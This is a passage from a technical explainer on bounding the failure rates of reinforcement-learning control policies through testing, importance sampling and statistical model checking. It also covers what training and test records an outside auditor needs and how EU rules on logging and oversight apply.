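(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The 95% means that this procedure sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this policy's failure rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on how reliable such policies usually are.

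Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572. At one minute per run, the larger test would take 208 days on a real robot. Tests on real robots are usually far shorter. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) bounds the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

A test of 1,000 runs can miss a rare failure. The Humanoid policy from the previous section failed 112 of 100,000 random tests, yet its chance of passing 1,000 in a row is (1 − 0.00112)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. A tester who got that record could correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%, but not that the policy never fails, because it would fall about 11 times in 10,000 uses. The tester would need about 2,700 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

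### When some runs fail

A few failures do not rule out a useful bound. The *Clopper–Pearson* method finds the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a 5% chance. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use it to test policies that a customer can run but not open. They calculate how many runs it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time:

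| Failures seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | 45 | 77 | 105 | 184 | 306 | 2,275 |

They suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks possible, but the table applies only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. A policy that fails just over 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing the 45-run test. If the tester can respond to failures by extending the test to 77 runs and then to 105, the policy's chance of passing at some stage rises to about 18%. Stopping early requires a test designed for it, such as the one *Physical AI* describes for comparing robot policies, which saves up to 32% of the trials.

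Average returns are harder to bound than failure rates. In one CORE-RL task, a policy had an average return of 21.7 over 10,000 runs, but the guaranteed lower bound on its true average was −278. The bound is this low because it includes the possibility of rare, extreme returns anywhere in the assumed range. Counting each run as a pass or a failure avoids this problem.

### Failures from a directed search

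The share of failures in a directed search depends on which cases the search selects, so it can't be read as the policy's failure rate. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, prior random testing needed 63 tests on average to find the first failure in Cart Pole, but a failure rate of 1 in 63 would be seven times too high. In Mountain Car, a different search needed more than 96,000 tests, which would suggest a rate over 50 times too low.

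*Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of tests if the tester draws them at random with known probabilities. Each failed run counts according to how common its start is in normal use:

```
weight         = probability of the start in normal use / probability in the test
estimated rate = sum of the weights of failed runs / number of runs
```

Suppose a Mountain Car policy fails from 0.1% of the permitted starts, all inside a narrow strip that makes up 1% of the starting range. The tester draws half the starts from the strip and half from the whole range. This raises the probability of starting in the strip from 0.01 to 0.505, so the tester weights each failure by 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. In 1,000 runs, the tester can expect about 50 failures, which is 5% of the runs, but the weighted estimate is about 0.1%, in line with the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 14% of the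 true rate, whereas 1,000 runs drawn only from the whole range would give a typical error about as large as the rate itself.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this kind of mixture. If a share α of the tests comes from the suspicious region and the rest from normal use, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). The Clopper–Pearson method no longer applies, because a failure counts as its weight instead of as one. They derive a replacement:

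```
upper bound = estimate + √( 2V · ln(2/β) / N ) + 7W · ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) )
```

V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, N is the number of runs and 1 − β is the confidence. In the Mountain Car example, 1,000 runs give an upper bound of about 1.9%, while ordinary testing with one failure in 1,000 runs gives 0.47%. The two bounds are about equal at 100,000 runs, and the weighted bound is tighter only beyond that. Importance sampling can therefore need far more runs to give a tight bound than to give a good estimate. In a cruise-control simulation, Dietrich and colleagues found that their bound approached the true rate faster than the ordinary bound as they added runs.

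The reduction in test runs matters most when failures are very rare. At a failure rate of one in a billion, ordinary testing may need billions of runs, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

### When the search misses a failure region

Suppose the Mountain Car policy also fails from another 0.1% of starts, far from the strip, so its true failure rate is 0.2%. Only the half of the tests drawn from the whole range can start in this second region. With 1,000 runs, there is a 61% chance that none starts there. The estimate then stays near 0.1%, with an apparent error of 14%, and the results show no sign of a problem. If one run starts there, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.3%. The method is correct on average, but most testers would get too low a number. If the tester drew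 every start from the strip, no number of runs would reveal the second region.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that such an underestimate can go unnoticed. In one case covered by their theorem, a disturbance follows the standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the disturbance is at least 3 or at most −2. The true failure rate is 2.4%. A tester who knows only about the failures above 3 might centre the tests on 3. Each run then has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of producing a disturbance of −2 or below, so the estimate settles near 0.13%, about one-eighteenth of the true rate. The spread of the results doesn't reveal the error, because it reflects only the failures that the tests reach.

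Newer methods try to cover several failure regions. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, combine several sampling distributions that can change the disturbances throughout a run. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains its distributions to stay apart so that they don't all concentrate on the same failures. These methods make missing a failure region less likely but cannot rule it out for an arbitrary system.

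Arief and colleagues instead aim for an overestimate by learning a region that contains every failure. This works if making a disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a success. Starting states in Mountain Car probably do not meet this condition, since the failures that Lin and colleagues found were clustered in the middle of the range. An auditor who receives a weighted estimate should therefore ask how many ordinary runs it includes, and calculate a separate bound from those runs alone.

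### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* applies these ideas to a precisely stated property of a whole run, such as "the car reaches 0.45 within 999 steps and never touches the left wall". A program simulates many independent runs and counts those that satisfy the property. It then uses the count either to estimate the probability that a run satisfies the property or to test whether that probability exceeds a threshold (*Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking*, 2015).

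A threshold test can make two mistakes, rejecting a good system or accepting a bad one, and the tester sets a limit on the chance of each. Estimating the probability itself can take far more runs. A standard formula in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) requires about 1.84 million runs for an estimate within 0.001 at 95% confidence. The number is this large because the formula has to work for any probability, including 50%, where results vary most. If no run fails, 2,995 runs are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence.

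Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, build such a check into training. They use no critic or replay buffer. Their method is an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the network's weights, runs the changed networks, and moves the weights towards the changes that worked best. It alternates between training and checking:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and any disturbances during the run.
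2. Train a policy that meets the safety rules in all of them and has the highest possible worst-case return.
3. Run the policy on fresh random scenarios. A run fails if it breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated return.
4. If any runs fail, add their scenarios to the set and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The check in step 3 comes from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to design a controller for an industrial model with 1,276 equations. Curcio and colleagues set the check to show, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios fail.

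For Humanoid, the final policy passed with a minimum return of 12,240, higher than the best average return of the other methods compared, 11,888. On Ant it reached 6,505, well below the best average of 10,133. The method also produced policies that passed with small random errors in the sensors and motors. Training for Humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 hours on one core. SAC took about nine hours on one graphics card.

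The team also applied the safety part of the check to 25 published policies for four simulated robots. Six passed, including two of the four TD3 policies but none of the four SAC policies.

The guarantee for the policies that Curcio and colleagues call "formally verified" allows 1% of scenarios to fail, so it doesn't support their statement that the Humanoid policy never falls from any starting state. A 1% failure rate is about nine times the rate for the Humanoid policy that Lin and colleagues tested.

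The proof also has a gap because it accounts only for the final check. The method may run many checks, each with a 1% chance of passing a policy that is not good enough, so the chance of passing such a policy could approach 10% over ten checks. In practice, the long tests probably make up for this. A single check needs only 459 clean runs, but the paper reports "well over 1000". A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so even 100 checks would leave the total risk below 1%.

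### What an auditor has to check

The runs must be independent. Repeating a deterministic Mountain Car run 1,000 times from the same start gives the same result every time, so it counts as one run. *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots may share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose a tester runs 100 trials on each of ten days, and some failures depend on how the robot was calibrated that morning. For those failures, the record is closer to ten independent trials than to 1,000, and ten clean trials give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

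The tests must also match the conditions of use. In the CORE-RL experiments, a policy for a four-legged robot with a speed limit failed 0.8% of 10,000 ordinary runs. With random sensor errors of about 5% of each sensor's range, it failed 92% of runs. Yet it stayed within its allowance for speeding in all 10,000 noisy runs, presumably because the robot could hardly walk. A test oracle that checked only this allowance would have recorded no failures in the noisy runs.

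Each added test condition gives a bad policy another chance to pass. GS and colleagues therefore use a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of conditions. One policy for a simulated car failed 4.6% of 10,000 ordinary runs. If this were the only condition, the upper bound on the policy's true failure rate would be about 4.9%, just inside the 5% limit. With nine conditions, the corrected bound is 5.1%, and the policy fails the test.

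The bound holds only while the policy and everything that affects its behaviour stay fixed. Like a proof, it applies to one set of weights, so it no longer holds after further training or retraining with another seed. Changing how often the controller acts, or how many past measurements it receives, can also invalidate the bound.

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the developer used the same results to choose the checkpoint. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 runs. If a developer tests 20 such checkpoints on separate sets of 299 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a clean record. Reporting only that one would suggest a failure rate below 1%, although all 20 fail 1% of the time. The simplest remedy is to choose a checkpoint first and then test it on 299 new runs. The developer can instead apply a statistical correction for testing 20 checkpoints,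 which raises the requirement to 597 clean runs each. The same problem arises when a developer picks the best of several training seeds, or repairs a policy and tests it again until it passes.

### Compared with a worst-case proof

A proof about the closed loop covers every permitted start, however often each occurs, whereas a clean test record leaves room for exceptions. After 2,995 clean runs of Mountain Car, failures could still fill just under 0.1% of the starting range of −0.6 to −0.4, an interval about 0.0002 wide. If an operator started the car in that interval every morning, it would fail every time. The test result would still be correct, because it assumed random starts. A proof would have exposed the interval or ruled it out.

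The number of test runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs for both Mountain Car and Humanoid, and the tester doesn't need the weights or the equations of motion. By contrast, Marzari and colleagues describe formal verification of properties over time as intractable for systems with many variables or long runs. Testing also shows roughly how often a policy fails, which a single counterexample does not.

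Both guarantees depend on the model, so neither covers effects that it leaves out, such as the reflections in the LiDAR study.

A developer can also combine proof with testing. Suppose a tool proves the property for starts that make up 90% of normal use but runs out of time on the rest. If 1,000 random runs from the remaining 10% are all clean, at most 0.3% of those starts fail, with 95% confidence. Over all starts, the bound is 0.03%. Testing alone would take about 10,000 clean runs to reach the same bound.

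## What records and access does an audit need?

An outsider can rely on a proof or a clean test record only after establishing that the machine runs the weights that were analysed or tested, and that any tests took place as described. The evidence needed depends on the claim. The table covers three claims a developer might make: "this policy came from this training run", "this behaviour was tested before release" and "this incident had this cause".

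| Record | Origin of the policy | Tests before release | Cause of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor weights and the code around them | Compare with the last checkpoint | Compare with the tested version | Recompute the actions |
| Reward code | Recompute the stored rewards | Not needed | Look for a missing penalty |
| Simulator version | Recompute stored steps | Rerun the tests | Recreate the situation |
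| Seeds | Repeat the random choices | Repeat the test cases | Retrain for comparison |
| Buffer contents | Repeat the updates | Not needed | See whether training covered the situation |
| Checkpoints | Check the run in short stretches | Identify the tested version | Find when a fault appeared |
| Test logs | Not needed | Check results, including failures | Look for earlier warnings |
| Inputs and actions in use | Not needed | Compare test conditions with real use | Reconstruct what happened |

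If a developer will not hand over the buffer, it can at least publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, so nobody can alter the buffer later without detection. However, the hash does not show that the contents are genuine or that training used them.

### Why seeds may not reproduce a run

With the code, settings and seeds, an auditor could try to repeat the training and compare the weights. This works only if the computer performs the calculations in the same order both times. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 in standard double precision, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

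If two runs differ by 10⁻¹⁶ and the difference grows by 1% with every update, it reaches 1 after about 3,700 updates. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing one bit of a network's starting weights led to a very different final network.

In reinforcement learning, the simulator is another source of such differences. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, may change the order of its operations depending on how the hardware schedules work, so runs with a fixed seed are not perfectly reproducible on a different system.

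*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such simulators on a steel ball that rolls down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes. Results varied significantly between runs, and between parallel copies within a run, even with identical starts. Repeatable results can also be wrong. For one simulator, MJX, the average distance between simulated and real cube positions was about 4 cm, with a reported spread of zero.

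Message delays can have the same effect even when no graphics processor is used. In the usual setup for the simulator behind *GzDRL*, the policy and the simulator exchange messages, and the delay determines which physics step an action affects. Over 100 trials with identical starts, the trajectories drifted apart. When the policy and simulator ran in one process, the trajectories were effectively identical. But the training runs that gave identical weights all used the same hardware, so an auditor with a different computer might not reproduce them.

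### What a logged buffer adds

If the developer recorded every transition, the auditor can check the run in small pieces without having to simulate all of it again:

1. Apply the reward code to a stored state and action, and compare the result with the stored reward.
2. Run the simulator for one step from that state, and compare the result with the stored next state.
3. Run the actor from the nearest checkpoint on the stored state. The stored action should differ from its output by little more than the exploration noise.
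4. Load a checkpoint, repeat the updates up to the next checkpoint, and compare the weights.

If the Mountain Car is at position −0.5, moving left at 0.01, and the policy applies full force to the left, the reward must be −0.1 and the next position −0.512. If the logged reward is −1, the published reward code did not produce it. Each check covers only a short calculation, so rounding errors accumulate little.

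The log has to include the transitions that the training buffer dropped. The fourth check also needs the order of the batches. For SAC, storing 256 four-byte indices for each of a million updates takes about 1 GB, but saving the random number generator's state takes almost no space.

Storage space is a weak reason for deleting transitions and checkpoints if the controller has no camera. A million transitions with 50 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take 200 MB. A two-legged walker with 24 state variables and four motors needs 53 numbers per transition, or 212 MB per million, and Mountain Car needs six, or 24 MB. A full SAC checkpoint for Mountain Car, with all five networks and the optimizer's running averages, takes about 3 MB. Images take much more space. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels is about 21 kB, so storing one per step adds 21 GB per million transitions.

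The fourth check resembles *proof of learning*, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes for confirming that a developer used only permitted data. The developer gives the verifier checkpoints, the indices of the data used between them, and details such as the optimizer's state. The verifier repeats parts of the training and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from the checkpoints.

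The tolerance for rounding errors also makes forgery possible. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer can replace some data points with others that produce almost the same updates. A log that passes the check therefore shows only that the recorded data could have produced the policy.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make forgery harder by having the developer commit to a seed before training. They also use the fact that a network fits data unusually well just after training on it. Their checks caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a network's behaviour with occasional replays, and can determine whether training included or excluded particular data. They tested this on language models with 100 million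 to 2 billion weights.

These methods aim to avoid a complete rerun, which for a large model takes as much compute as the original training, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out. Many control policies train in hours or even minutes, so an auditor can often do several complete reruns. Verifying the training data is harder because the policy creates its own data during training. A valid proof for a language model can start from a fixed dataset, but an auditor of a SAC policy also has to check that the simulator and earlier versions of the actor could have produced the transitions.

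Even a perfect record of one run does not show how many other runs the developer discarded. For an auditor to know that number, the developer would have to register every planned run and its seed with an outsider before training.

### "This behaviour was tested before release"

The auditor first compares the hash of the tested actor with that of the actor in the machine. The comparison must also cover the code that rescales inputs and outputs, the time between actions, and any shield.

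The test log needs each starting state, the random seed, the simulator version, the oracle and the result. If it also contains every state and action, the auditor can apply the oracle to the recorded runs even if the simulator would not reproduce them exactly. A full log also shows what the tests covered. For example, a developer might claim to have tested braking near the wall in 1,000 Mountain Car runs when the log shows that the car came near the wall in only ten of them.

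Rerunning a random sample of tests can expose false records. If 10% of the recorded results are wrong, rerunning 29 tests gives a 95% chance of including at least one wrong result. This assumes that the simulator is repeatable enough to show the error.

An audit needs outside evidence of when the tests were run, because a developer can change the clock on its own computer. The developer could deposit a hash of the test log with a third party before release. The log should cover every version tested and every failed attempt, because selecting the best result afterwards weakens the statistical evidence.

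### "This incident had this cause"

Suppose a Mountain Car hits the left wall. Its recorded positions on the last three steps were −1.100, −1.146 and −1.188, but its recorded velocity was −0.02 each time. The positions show that the car was moving more than twice as fast as the sensor reported.

The auditor can feed the recorded inputs to the deployed actor and compare its outputs with the recorded actions. If they differ, the machine may have run different weights, or other software may have changed the commands. If they match, the policy produced those actions, but this alone does not show that it caused the outcome.

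To test whether the sensor fault caused the crash, the auditor reruns the simulation from a state in which the car could still have stopped, using the correct velocity reading. If the car now stops, the wrong reading caused the crash. If it still crashes, correcting the sensor would not have prevented the accident. The result could be wrong if the simulator omits an effect relevant to the crash.

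To explain why the policy learned to respond badly, the auditor also needs the training records in order to change the suspected data or reward and retrain with several seeds.

The operating log needs the raw measurements, the processed inputs, the actor's outputs, the commands sent to the motors, any shield interventions, and the version of the weights. If the network has a memory, the log must also include the memory's contents at some starting point. With 50 four-byte numbers per step and 50 steps per second, an hour of logging takes 36 MB.

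### What each level of access allows

| Access | Origin of the policy | Tests before release | Cause of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare its actions with those of policies trained on known data | Run new tests | Check whether recorded inputs give the recorded actions |
| Weights as well | Match the file to a published hash | Confirm the tested version and prove properties | Change internal signals and measure the effect |
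| Whole training process | Repeat the updates and inspect the data | Find failed tests and discarded versions | Retrain without the suspected cause |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should at least have access to a system's outputs, because this gives concrete evidence about the system itself. For a controller, this requires sending test signals to the computer in the machine, because a developer's online service might run a different policy, or sample SAC's actions at random when the machine uses the deterministic ones.

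With access to the weights, auditors can check the finished policy much more thoroughly, but they learn little about its history. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can interpret an audit properly only if they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

Developers may refuse to share training records for commercial reasons. Encryption does not fully solve this because the verifier has to decrypt the weights to repeat the training steps, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes.

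### Testing whether a policy used a given dataset

Someone who published recordings of a robot may suspect that a company trained a policy on them. Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ORL-AUDITOR*, test this using only the policy's outputs. Their method applies to *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset and collects no data of its own:

1. Train a critic on the dataset, and train 15 policies on it with different seeds.
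2. For each recorded run, ask these policies and the suspect policy which action they would take in every state.
3. Use the critic to estimate the return of each action, which gives one sequence of estimates per policy.
4. Measure how far each sequence is from the average of the 15. If the suspect's distance is not an outlier at the 1% level, conclude that it trained on the recording.

They tested policies from four algorithms, including an offline version of TD3. The table gives the ranges of average error rates across algorithms, using the default distance measure:

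| Test | Missed use of the dataset | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, two-legged walker and Ant | 0.1–5.0% | 0–11.7% |
| Public HalfCheetah datasets | 1.5–2.9% | 0% |
| The same datasets, with a defence against detection | 7–48% | 0% |

The paper's summary gives a false-positive rate below 2.88%, but its detailed results include a rate of 11.7% for the offline TD3 policies on the walker. Those policies had learned the task badly, which made it harder to tell which data they had used. The defence hides the dataset by splitting it into five parts, training a network on each, and answering each query with networks that did not train on the queried example. Adding strong random noise to the actions also hides the dataset, but makes the policy perform worse.

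An older kind of test, *membership inference*, checks whether a particular record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) developed such tests for single runs and for groups of runs. When Du and colleagues applied that approach without new data from the environment, its accuracy was 45% to 48%, no better than guessing.

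The comparison is not quite fair, because the older method had to distinguish two random halves of the same dataset, while the policies ORL-AUDITOR had to clear were trained on entirely different datasets, collected by other agents. ORL-AUDITOR's results therefore support conclusions about a whole dataset, although it gives a verdict for each recording. They don't show that it can detect whether a developer removed one recording and kept the rest. They also don't cover ordinary SAC or TD3 policies, whose replay buffers change throughout training.

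A developer may also claim to have removed the influence of certain recordings from a finished policy. *TOUR* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that a single membership score can overstate how well the removal worked. The score may fall because the policy has stopped working, or because only a different test would detect the remaining traces. The paper recommends using several tests to compare the edited policy with one retrained without the recordings, and checking that the edited policy still performs well.

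### Policies that keep learning after release

If a robot acts 20 times a second and updates its actor after every step, it runs about 1.7 million different policies in a day. Saving a standard SAC actor for Mountain Car after every update would take 464 GB, while logging the transitions, at 50 numbers each, would take about 350 MB. With that log, an auditor could repeat the updates from the last full checkpoint to recover the policy that was running at the time of an accident, but only if the hardware makes the updates repeatable.

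A simpler arrangement is to train a separate copy and replace the working actor with it once a minute. This produces 1,440 versions a day, which take less than 400 MB to save. The operating log can then record which version produced each action. The developer can also test each version before it takes control, and longer intervals between replacements leave more time for testing.

If testing every version is impractical, the developer needs a guarantee that still holds after each update. A shield can provide one, and so can a proof that covers all weights within a region, as long as the updates keep the weights inside that region. The auditor then has to check the shield or the limits on the updates, along with the log of interventions.

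The data also need labels because their source changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the environment version, the policy that collected the data, the reward definition, timestamps, units and any filtering. Without these details, an auditor might treat transitions from an old motor and a new one as evidence about the same machine.

### What European rules require

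As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A learned controller would usually fall under the later date. It can be high-risk if its failure endangers people or property and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

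For a product such as a surgical robot, the AI Act will require technical documentation that describes the training methods and data and includes signed test reports. Article 12 requires automatic logs of events throughout the system's life, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system and intervene or stop it. None of these articles specifies whether a controller's log must contain every input and action, or whether the developer must keep seeds, checkpoints or a replay buffer. The Act also doesn't specify what human oversight should involve when a policy acts faster than a person can react.

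The Act covers reinforcement learning because its definition of AI does not depend on the training method. The 2026 amendments add a category for "AI systems that learn from their environment" to the list that assessment bodies use when they apply for authorisation. The amendments do not specify whether this means learning in a simulator, after release or both.

If a policy will change in use, the AI Act lets the provider describe the planned changes in advance. Changes within the assessed plan do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The Act does not specify how much the weights or behaviour may change. Systems on the market before the new dates generally come under the rules only after a significant change in design, and the Act does not specify whether retraining the same network with a new seed counts as one.

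The amendments moved machinery, including most industrial robots, out of the group of products to which these articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and contains rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must also be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year. These rules clearly cover policies that keep learning. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether they also cover a policy that stopped learning before release. The regulation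 also doesn't specify which data to record.

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, but the European Union said that delays in preparing them were one reason for the postponement. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers may use the relevant AI Act standards to show that they meet the machinery requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning its guidance on machine learning into rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the plan, which responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them as a team. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation, and intends to extend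 the framework to reinforcement learning later. A manufacturer seeking approval for a flight controller trained with SAC therefore cannot rely on the first proposal to define the evidence it needs. The announced extensions also do not list learning during operation separately.
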